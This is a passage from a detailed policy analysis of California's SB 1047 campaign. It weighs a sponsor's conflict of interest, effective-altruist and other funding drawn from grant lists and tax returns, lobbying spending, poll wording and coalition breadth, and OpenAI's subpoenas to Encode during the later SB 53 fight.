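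Audit laws often create business for auditors. Supporters of AB 1405 treated this as an advantage in 2025. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would help create "a new professional sector of AI auditors" and good jobs in California. There would have been little reason to criticize SB 1047 just because some firms could make money from it. Hendrycks's position was different because he owned part of such a firm while urging legislators to pass the bill in the name of public safety.

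### Actual, potential or apparent

Hendrycks had at most a potential conflict of interest over the bill's audits. Gray Swan did not sell compliance audits and would have had to start selling them to profit from them directly. Within days of the criticism, the company said it would not do so.

His conflict of interest over the testing duties was actual. He owned part of a company that sold tests of AI models while he campaigned for a bill that would have required the largest developers to test theirs. Under its British contract, the company was already working on one of the dangers named in the bill. He could have gained before anyone built a covered model, because a company's shares can rise in value as soon as investors expect it to have more customers. This answers the possible defense that the conflict was only potential because no such model yet existed. Gray Swan therefore understated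 the problem when it said that he was divesting to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The conflict was an actual one, though it may have been small, and it does not show that Hendrycks gave bad advice or supported testing for the money. Because of it, he should have told Wiener and the committees about his stake before advising them on testing, and either given it up then or left that part of the bill to others.

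After he gave up the shares, only an apparent conflict remained. He still advised Gray Swan, and he may have wanted it to succeed because he had helped found it and it used his research. But he no longer had a financial reason to want developers to buy its products. To show that the financial conflict lasted into August, when legislators settled the final text, critics would need evidence that he kept the shares past July or sold them at a price that reflected the bill's chances. None seems to have produced any.

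## What effective-altruist funding paid for

The complaint about effective-altruist money was broader than the Gray Swan charge, which concerned one man's shares. The people who made it in 2024 often treated three different claims as one: that the money made the sponsors' work possible, that it shaped what they believed, and that it bought Wiener's support. Grant lists and tax returns are good evidence on the first claim but much weaker evidence on the other two, because they record payments without showing whether those payments changed anyone's views or decisions.

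### Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS

Ball wrote that CAIS had received "nearly $10m" from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it, a slight underestimate. Two sets of grant announcements, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, list four awards, all made before SB 1047 was introduced. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

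| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of operations |
| Total | $12,485,288 | |

CAIS had won $10.6 million of this by September 2023, when Wiener published his outline. Ball may have counted only the general-support grants of November 2022 and April 2023, which total $9.2 million.

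Good Ventures describes the February 2023 grant as support for philosophers working on AI safety, a workshop on making AI models resistant to attack, and prizes at a machine-learning conference, none of which had anything to do with legislation. CAIS could spend general support funding on anything a charity may do, including lobbying within the legal limits, but it also had to pay for researchers and computing power.

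The exit grant is harder to interpret. A funder usually makes one when it is ending its regular support, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason for this one. The grant covered a year starting around October 2023, the award date that Good Ventures gives, so Open Philanthropy's money helped keep CAIS running for almost the whole life of SB 1047. Yet Open Philanthropy had apparently decided to end its support before there was a bill, which would be odd if it was using CAIS to get a law passed.

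CAIS depended heavily on a few donors. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built from tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024, 71 percent of it from Good Ventures. However, the profile omits two of Open Philanthropy's four grants and does not list Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, as a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn to make, lists about $3.4 million from him to CAIS over those two years. Some of that money may appear in the profile under the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the second-largest donor listed, which passes on gifts from people it need not identify.

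Open Philanthropy provided between 63 and 73 percent of the identifiable grants to CAIS from November 2022 to the end of 2024, depending on how much the combined lists overlap. Adding Tallinn's grants raises the share to between 80 and 92 percent. Both shares would be lower if measured against CAIS's total income, which could also include small donations and other revenue.

### Who paid for the Action Fund

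None of those four Open Philanthropy grants went to the Action Fund, which raised its own money. The public copy of its tax return withholds its donors' names, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly lists Tallinn's grants. The other figures below come from the Action Fund's returns. Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc* reproduces the 2023 return, and Siviq, another site that publishes nonprofits' filings, reproduces the 2024 return.

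| Action Fund | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $718,870 | $3,532,366 |
| Grants recommended from Tallinn | $420,000 | $2,621,000 |
| Total spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Cash at year's end | $606,431 | $1,887,441 |

If the Action Fund received all of Tallinn's grants in the years shown, he supplied about 72 percent of its contributions. The remaining $1.2 million or so would then have come from donors whose names are not public. Moskovitz could be one of them, but there is no evidence that he is. Opponents were broadly right to call the lobbying effort EA-funded, since Tallinn has also given to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to many groups that work on catastrophic risk. But they usually pointed to Open Philanthropy, while the Action Fund's largest known donor was Tallinn.

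One million dollars of Tallinn's 2024 money came through a body that does not take applications. Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters discuss what they want to support and then approach groups themselves, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The stated purpose of the $1 million was general support, with no mention of SB 1047.

It is less clear whether CAIS also gave money to its affiliate, the Action Fund. A grant from CAIS could be among the ordinary contributions on the Action Fund's two tax returns. Neither return lists any contributions from "related organizations", but the Action Fund evidently did not count CAIS as one, since in 2024 it told the Internal Revenue Service that it had no related tax-exempt organization. CAIS's own returns would settle this, because a charity must list its larger grants to other organizations. The Action Fund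 also used $98,798 worth of donated services and facilities in 2024, from a source it did not name in its return.

The Action Fund spent only $139,139 in 2023, when the sponsors began adding technical detail to Wiener's outline. More than half of that was the pay of its director, Varun Krovi. Campaigning for a bill costs much more than helping to write one, and in 2024 the Action Fund spent $570,202 on staff and $765,098 on unspecified outside services, in addition to its lobbyists and lawyers. Some of this paid for other work, since the Action Fund was also active in Washington. It ended the year with $1.9 million in cash, so the SB 1047 campaign never used a good deal of what donors had given.

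The 2023 return also bears on who approached whom, because it dates the Action Fund's formation to July 2023, two months before Wiener published his outline. Calvin has said Wiener contacted the sponsors after the outline, and also that the group formed after Wiener's approach. Both statements can be true only if Wiener was already talking to CAIS by that summer. In that case, CAIS may have had a chance to comment on the outline, though Wiener's announcement did not mention it.

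According to the 2024 return, the Action Fund's directors and officers had to disclose conflicts of interest to the organization. Hendrycks was its unpaid president, so he would have had to report his stake in Gray Swan internally. The board had only two voting members, which left few people to review such a disclosure.

### Encode and Economic Security California Action

Encode began with money from outside effective altruism. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile from a conservative-run site that tracks advocacy groups, says Encode's first funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The Susan Crown Exchange says Encode also received a grant from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which the Exchange backs. The fund's other backers include the Omidyar Network, Pinterest and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan set up. Its grants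 range from $50,000 to $125,000. Encode's *Donate* page also lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance, without amounts or dates.

At least two of Encode's funders have ties to the movement. Tallinn gave it $50,000 in 2024 and $516,000 in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute announced another $250,000 for Encode in February 2025 (*Encode*, 2025). Tallinn co-founded the institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and backed SB 1047. Quach called the institute "EA-friendly" and reported that Musk had donated millions to it (*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, 2024).

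Encode's known EA-linked funding came to $50,000 in the year of SB 1047 and $766,000 in the year after the veto. Encode may have received earlier gifts, but on these figures the money mostly came after its work on the bill, so it cannot explain why Encode took up the bill. Encode's total income for 2023 and 2024 is hard to establish. Tallinn's 2024 grant went to the March On Foundation on Encode's behalf, which suggests that another charity was then holding at least some of Encode's money and reporting it on that charity's own return.

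Encode says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies, though it accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. The policy does not rule out indirect corporate money, such as Pinterest's contribution to the youth fund. Encode's funders themselves became a subject of dispute during the fight over SB 53.

Less is known about Economic Security California Action. InfluenceWatch calls it a subsidiary, so some of its income may appear only in its parent's accounts. The parent's tax returns would show how large the operation was in 2023 and 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to the group or to the Economic Security Project, and Ball doesn't mention either in his argument about EA money. Federal law lets advocacy groups keep their donors' names private, so finding the group's donors would require searching the tax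 returns of private foundations, which must publish the grants they make.

### Lobbying on both sides

Google, which opposed SB 1047, spent more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organization in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). This total doesn't show that the bill's sponsors faced overwhelming spending, because Google gave $9.75 million of it to two associations that ran advertisements against two other bills, which would have made technology companies pay for journalism. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) also linked the record quarter to one of those journalism bills.

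Those payments left about $950,000 for the rest of Google's lobbying that quarter. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* reported that Google had lobbied the governor's office and several state agencies, and had lobbied on more than 30 bills. CalMatters confirmed that SB 1047 was one of Google's targets, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on the bill, because California requires companies to report only a quarterly total.

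| Organization | Period in 2024 | Reported lobbying | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June | About $522,000 | All California lobbying |
| Google | July–September | $10.7 million | All California lobbying, including $9.75 million to the two associations |
| Amazon | July–September | More than $918,000 | All California lobbying |
| Meta | July–September | Nearly $366,000 | All California lobbying |
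| Action Fund | Full year | $501,237 | Outside lobbyists only, in California and elsewhere |

The Action Fund's figure comes from a federal tax return and leaves out its own employees, so it is not directly comparable with the others. A broader measure is the $2.4 million it spent on all its work that year. Google, Amazon and Meta together spent about $2.2 million in the third quarter, excluding Google's payments to the two associations. Both sums include work unrelated to SB 1047. They do not support the claim that the companies outspent the sponsors many times over on this bill.

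The opponents probably spent more in total because there were so many of them. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied against the bill, and that OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Trade associations and venture capital firms were active too. But some of this effort would never appear in a lobbying report. Wiener told reporters that Google's work against his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" at the Capitol and took place mostly online. Comparing the three sponsors' quarterly reports to the state with the opponents' reports would be fairer, although they would not separate spending on SB 1047 from spending on other bills.

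### Whether the money shaped the sponsors' work and beliefs

The case that funding made the sponsors' work possible is strong for the Action Fund, which could hardly have hired lobbyists and lawyers on that scale without Tallinn's money, and for CAIS, at least at the size it had reached by 2023. The case is weak for Encode, which had existed for three years before the bill, and there is no evidence for it for Economic Security California Action. Complete donor lists and each group's spending on SB 1047 would give a firmer answer. Wiener had already taken an interest in the subject, so even the Action Fund's money seems to have paid for technical help and a campaign.

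The claim that funding shaped the sponsors' beliefs needs more evidence. Hendrycks and Zhang founded CAIS to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy then funded that work. A funder that looks for people who share its views will have grantees who agree with it, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Encode did broaden its focus from biased algorithms to include catastrophic risk, but the known grants from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute came too late to explain this well.

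Other grants show that a donor's identity is weak evidence of a recipient's views. OpenAI's nonprofit gave CAIS $333,333 for safety research in 2024, according to Grantable, the same year OpenAI opposed the bill CAIS's affiliate was promoting. Tallinn gave $115,000 in 2021 to a program for India at the Mercatus Center, where Ball worked when he wrote his attack on EA influence, but that grant is no reason to think Tallinn shaped Ball's opinions.

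Evidence of real influence would be a condition in a grant agreement, a funder's comments on a draft of the bill, or a change of position soon after a payment. None of these has come to light. But Ball's complaint about a lopsided debate doesn't depend on such evidence, because donors can change what legislators hear by paying people who already agree with them to work on an issue full time.

### The housing connection

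Ball traced Wiener's loyalty to the bill to housing politics years earlier. Wiener is a leading ally of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more housing. Open Philanthropy funded that movement early and, by Ball's account, had given it around $5 million by late 2023. About $500,000 of this had reached California YIMBY, an advocacy group, by the time it sponsored Wiener's SB 10, a 2021 law that made it easier for cities to permit buildings of up to ten homes. Ball wrote that "lines of communication had already been open" between Wiener and effective altruists for years, and that Wiener's agreement with them on AI was therefore unsurprising.

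The relationship may well have helped, since a legislator who has worked with a group's grantees on one subject is more likely to take a call from their friends about another. It could also have given Wiener reason to think people in this circle were serious about policy. But the money went to an advocacy group, and Ball cited no payment to Wiener or his campaigns.

Wiener's interest in housing also did not depend on Open Philanthropy. He had already written SB 35, a major housing law, in 2017, the year California YIMBY began. The group had other wealthy backers, including the payments company Stripe, which gave it $1 million in 2018, twice the amount Ball attributed to Open Philanthropy. Many technology executives also publicly supported Wiener's housing bills. If help with housing had bought influence over AI policy, the technology industry should have gained some too, yet Wiener carried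 a bill that much of the industry fought.

The timing also counts against any suggestion of a plan, because Open Philanthropy would have had to fund zoning reform before 2021 partly to win over a senator for an AI bill that nobody had yet proposed. Ball did not allege such a plan. He also suggested that Wiener thought California had to act because Congress would not, an explanation that does not involve money. Wiener made a similar argument to Quach in June 2024, saying a state law was needed because a future president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI.

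Google's donations that year are similarly hard to interpret. According to LAist, the company gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on September 13, 2024, two weeks after the legislature adjourned. Some of the legislators had voted for SB 1047 and others may have voted against it. The date alone doesn't establish what Google wanted or whether it got anything.

Wiener's calendar and emails from 2023 could show whether his contacts in the housing movement introduced him to CAIS. His campaigns' public contribution reports would show whether EA donors also gave to him directly. Another test is whether Assembly members who had worked closely with California YIMBY were more likely than their colleagues to vote for SB 1047, as they should have been if the housing connection mattered.

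## How the sponsors promoted the bill and how wide its support was

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about how many people wanted it. Ball thought the demand came almost entirely from effective altruists. In August 2024, Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, described a "massive public outcry" against the bill, while Senator Scott Wiener called its opponents a small, vocal minority, according to Albergotti (2024) in *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*. Later that month, Calvin said in an announcement from Wiener's office after the Assembly vote that "the vast majority of Californians" supported the bill. Casado was counting prominent people in research and business, while Calvin was relying on polls.

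### What each sponsor did

The three sponsors made different arguments from the beginning. In February, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted all of them in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Calvin spoke of avoiding AI's "most severe risks", and Revanur spoke of protecting her generation and later ones. Olle, who did not mention catastrophe, said that a few corporations dominated the AI market and that CalCompute would open it up.

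The Action Fund did much of the technical explaining. Hendrycks testified to legislators, Calvin went through the provisions in long interviews, and the group commissioned a poll in May. Once the bill reached Newsom, the sponsors used a campaign website to direct supporters to his office. On one page, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, they supplied a telephone script and a sample message, but asked people who wrote formal letters to use their own words. On another, *Help spread the word!*, they asked social-media creators to post short videos and offered to draft scripts for them. The sponsors therefore prompted some of the public support they later cited. This is normal in lobbying, and the bill's opponents did it too; the Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto.

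Encode brought in young people and, later, actors. In September Revanur wrote an opinion article with Jason George, an actor in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* and a board member of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Gandhi also answered the House Democrats who opposed SB 1047, arguing on a campaign website page titled *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill was meant to protect startups and open-source developers.

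Economic Security California Action presented the bill as a check on corporate power. In its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. It praised a clause, then in the bill, that required AI and cloud companies to publish their prices and banned price discrimination. A union or progressive group could accept that argument without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Economic Security California Action was the natural link to such organizations, although the sponsors' releases do not credit any one sponsor with recruiting the unions.

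In a joint statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors said more than 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 had signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group. Even if every signer lived in California, they made up fewer than one in 5,000 residents. Some of the letters to Newsom came from effective altruists, since a post on the movement's online forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, thanked readers who had written.

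The joint statement also listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, alongside unions and professors. That figure came from the Action Fund's poll in May, and answering the poll did not make respondents members of the coalition.

### The coalition in April and in September

For the bill's first hearing, in April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 38 supporters besides the sponsors. About a third were AI safety research groups, student clubs or campaigns, such as Redwood Research and MIT AI Alignment. Most of the others were startups, small firms and investors. Only two clearly had a large membership outside the technology world: a council of Iron Workers' unions and the California network of Indivisible, a progressive group. In its summary, the committee mentioned support from "labor organizations", but the Iron Workers' council was the only one on the list.

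Ball's description fits that list fairly well. But the nine registered opponents were all business associations, so neither side showed much sign of a popular movement.

By September the list had grown to more than 100 organizations and companies, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The table below sorts some of the better-known supporters by their connection to effective altruism. A connection means funding, membership or a close working relationship, and it doesn't establish why anyone supported the bill.

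| Connection to effective altruism | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Close | Redwood Research and the training program ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, both of which Open Philanthropy has funded; the Future of Life Institute; the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom Alexander called a long-time effective altruist |
| Partial or unclear | Hinton and Bengio, who signed CAIS's statement on extinction; Musk, a donor to the Future of Life Institute; employees of AI companies |
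| None apparent | The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and SAG-AFTRA; the National Organization for Women; the Latino Community Foundation; the law professor Lawrence Lessig; the software company Notion |

More than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter supporting the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signers included Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and the head of legal at xAI. It is hard to tell how independent of the sponsors the employees were, since some safety researchers at these companies come from the same circles as CAIS. But those still at OpenAI were publicly contradicting their employer, and they knew the technology better than most legislators did.

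The third row shows that support was not confined to effective altruists, but several of these groups came late. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which works to elect women, were still sending letters to Newsom in September, as The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The legislature had already voted by then, so the letters are good evidence of how wide the coalition became but cannot explain why 32 senators voted for the bill in May.

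Some late supporters also had other concerns. On September 19 a group of organizations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to disclose what data they trained their models on. The National Association of Voice Actors, or NAVA (2024), published the letter. Voice actors have an interest in knowing whether a company trained its model on their recordings, and SB 1047 would not have required companies to disclose this.

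### Why the actors signed

The best-known endorsement came on September 24, when more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They included Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and SAG-AFTRA president Fran Drescher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI...* (2024). They thanked Newsom for signing two bills that protected performers from digital imitation and said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone".

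In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduced, Ball wrote that Encode had recruited the actors, that they knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some did not believe in it. He attributed their support to "a more generalized dislike of technology in general and AI in particular".

The comedian Adam Conover backed the bill in a video in which he dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff", according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. Alexander, who supported the bill, thought SAG-AFTRA's letter read as if the union would endorse almost any measure against AI.

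But Conover also said that the billionaires who run the industry were "causing real risks they are not doing enough to prevent", and that is a reason to support a safety law. The actor Sean Astin sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own. The Verge reported that one of the signers had written the joint letter, and that SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside the entertainment industry that SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for. An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that many of them had read the whole bill, but that person was hardly neutral. Encode could still have found most of the signers.

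Supporters also respond that members of a coalition need not share one motive. Alexander wrote that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about distant catastrophes had "started to meet in the middle", and he hoped the left would accept his side as "potential allies of convenience". The bill's opponents were also a mixed group, which included advertisers, manufacturers, venture capitalists and open-source researchers.

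Ball's objection also undercuts his own claim about who wanted the bill. If the actors supported the bill because they disliked AI, then people outside effective altruism did want it, for their own reasons. The objection does show that the sponsors could not treat the letter as 125 informed opinions that an AI catastrophe was likely.

### The polls

Pollsters asked about the bill at least seven times between May and September 2024. All but one of the surveys found more support than opposition.

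| Poll | Who commissioned or promoted it | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | 77% support |
| AIPI, July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision, August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
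| AIPI, late August | AIPI | Statewide | 70% support |
| YouGov, September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank that favors regulation and openly aims to shape public opinion as well as measure it. Its August results come from *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* and from Lovely's article in The American Prospect. The YouGov poll, which the California sponsor's parent organization commissioned, produced a result similar to the Action Fund's. Because YouGov described the bill in almost the same words, the agreement mostly shows that similar questions get similar answers. The campaign then told creators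 on its website that "80% of Americans" supported the bill, though the opinion of Californians was more relevant to the governor.

The Chamber of Commerce's poll is the outlier, and its wording largely explains why. The table below compares its question, from Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), with the Action Fund's, from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024).

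| | Action Fund's question | Chamber's question |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Those building the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "Small startup companies" |
| Main effect | Companies must "test for safety risks" and add "reasonable safeguards" | A new agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" |
| Dangers mentioned | A power-grid shutdown, biological weapons, disruption of the financial system | Companies leaving and taking jobs with them |
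| Enforcement | The attorney general could hold companies "accountable" | "Tens of millions of dollars in fines" |
| Result | 77% support | 28% support, 46% oppose |

The Action Fund's question included no argument against the bill, while the Chamber's included none in favor and didn't mention safety. The Chamber's question was also misleading about startups, since the bill's cost threshold excluded nearly all of them. Just before asking it, the pollster told people that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, in a state that had roughly 18 million jobs. The Chamber told Lovely that the question's language came from the bill. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it produced only 46 percent opposition.

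The 49-point gap in support probably has causes besides wording. The surveys took place three months apart, Binder interviewed some people by telephone, and the Chamber's pollster offered "neutral" as an answer, which 26 percent chose.

Support varied with the question even when the same people were asked. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 74 percent support for requiring safety measures but 53 percent for creating the Frontier Model Division. After hearing both sides' arguments, 59 percent supported the bill, but only 47 percent wanted their legislators to vote for it, and 38 percent were unsure. The answer options mattered too. When AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure", 60 percent chose "just right".

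### The poll both sides worded

The most useful poll is the one that Ball, an opponent of the bill, wrote with AIPI's director, Daniel Colson. Because Ball had agreed to the wording, critics could not easily dismiss the results. The first question described the bill's audits, safety protocols and new state board, then gave an argument from each side. Respondents supported the bill by 62 percent to 25, the result Alexander cited. Among Republicans, 53 percent supported it.

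AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* shows that the bill's lead shrank as the survey went on. After a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent sided with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the pollsters named well-known people on each side and summarized their views, the split was 48 to 33. A real opposition campaign would have exposed voters to more such views, so this last result, which still favored the bill, may be a better guide to how a public vote might have started.

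The first question may also have understated the case against the bill, even though Ball helped write the question. The argument it gave against the bill was that harming open-source AI could concentrate power in the industry. People who follow AI policy care a great deal about that, but many voters would probably have cared more about jobs.

The opponents' strongest polling evidence was on which level of government should make AI safety policy. In the Chamber's survey, 51 percent said the federal government was the best place to make it, against 25 percent who said the state. Ball and Colson asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead, against 34 percent who wanted only federal rules. Many people seem to have preferred a national law but would have accepted a Californian one in the meantime.

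### What polls on an unfamiliar bill can show

Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, though neither AIPI's July questionnaire nor the Chamber's included a question about whether they had. People often give opinions on legislation they don't know about. When political scientists in Cincinnati asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third of respondents took a position on it.

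Polls are least reliable on questions about details. In early August AIPI reported that 56 percent of voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it, but few voters can have had a firm view of an agency that existed only in a draft bill. Colson presented the result as a public mandate against Anthropic's amendments. Wiener removed the division later that month, and AIPI's next poll found more support for the bill than before.

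The polls are more reliable on the general idea of making AI companies test their most powerful models, which most Californians in both parties liked under several different wordings. That support may have lasted. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, reported that 56 percent of those it surveyed in one Republican congressman's California district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. The group was campaigning against him, so its poll needs the same caution as the others.

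None of this shows that voters cared much about the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent said a legislator's support for it would make no difference to their vote, and AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other issues. Newsom could probably veto a bill that most voters liked without losing many of their votes. Gandhi, however, said in a remark reproduced on Encode's website that ordinary people reacted with "outrage" when they learned that technology companies were resisting simple safety measures.

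## The same charges against Encode in the fight over SB 53

On September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53. The sponsors again faced questions about their money, this time from OpenAI. The company suspected that a competitor was behind some of its critics, and it could use a lawsuit to demand their documents.

### The new bill and its sponsors

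After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on the largest AI models, which reported in June 2025. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53, which had been a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, to carry out the group's recommendations. Under the law, developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. But the state sets no standard for the risk plans, and the law doesn't bar the release of a dangerous model or require a way to shut one down.

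In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added the requirement for outside audits but delayed it to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the committee's second analysis. The final bill therefore lacked the audit rule at the center of the Gray Swan dispute. It still required large developers to describe how they used third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which could bring testing companies some business.

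Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, and Encode helped draft it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The third sponsor was a new group, Secure AI Project. Neither the committee, which listed the three sponsors, nor Encode AI (2025), which announced the July amendments, explained why the Action Fund was no longer among them. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three current sponsors, and did not credit the Action Fund.

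Two of the three sponsors, however, still had senior people who had worked with Hendrycks or for his organizations. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded and runs Secure AI Project, had been CAIS's policy lead. His co-founder Thomas Woodside had written a 2023 paper on catastrophic AI risks with Hendrycks. Calvin, formerly of the Action Fund, was now Encode's general counsel.

Beckstead also had closer ties to effective altruism than anyone at Encode whom critics had named in 2024. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as one of its early employees, and later ran the Future Fund, the charitable foundation that Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange financed until the exchange collapsed in 2022. Secure AI Project was a better example than Encode for anyone who shared Ball's concern about a small movement's influence.

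It is less clear who funds Secure AI Project. Beckstead's career suggests that he knows the movement's main donors, but it does not show which of them gave to the group. In 2026 the group endorsed Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor, according to his campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*. Charities cannot endorse candidates, so at least part of the group presumably has another legal form and may keep its donors' names private.

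### How OpenAI came to subpoena Encode

Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had led it away from its founding mission as a nonprofit. OpenAI was then trying to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and many AI safety groups objected. Encode filed an amicus brief, a written argument to the judge from someone outside the case. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments and addressed whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest.

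OpenAI countersued Musk, accusing him of harassing the company, and in August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had to face those claims (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to ask other people for evidence of what Musk had done. Its lawyers could do so by subpoena, a demand for documents that lawyers in a federal case can issue without first asking the judge.

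In early August, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and then on Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Legislators were still negotiating SB 53. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to tell the full story on X in October, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had knocked on his door one Tuesday evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

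Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company's law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin to arrange a time. If someone did call, the visit was less of a surprise than Calvin's account suggests. The call does not affect his more serious complaint, about the documents OpenAI wanted.

### The nine requests

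Kwon published the list of requests so that people could judge them for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed it in *OpenAI #15*. The table summarizes the nine requests, which seem to come from the subpoena to Calvin.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Whose involvement it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on the founding of Encode | Musk and his associates |
| 2 and 3 | Coordination and messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
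| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments | Musk and his companies |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Anyone |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | Anyone |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | Anyone, with Musk given as an example |
| 8 | Coordination on an open letter to OpenAI | Musk and his associates |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid for OpenAI or any other bid | Anyone, though Musk led the February bid |

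Most of the requests concern Musk, as Kwon said, but requests 5, 6 and 7 are much broader. The seventh would have required Calvin to give a company affected by SB 53 his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 was partly a whistleblower law, so people who had confided in Encode had particular reason to want those messages kept private.

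Kwon answered that "all" is standard language in a subpoena, and that lawyers for the two sides then negotiate what to hand over. That is a fair description of litigation, but even without the word "all", the seventh request would have covered documents on SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk.

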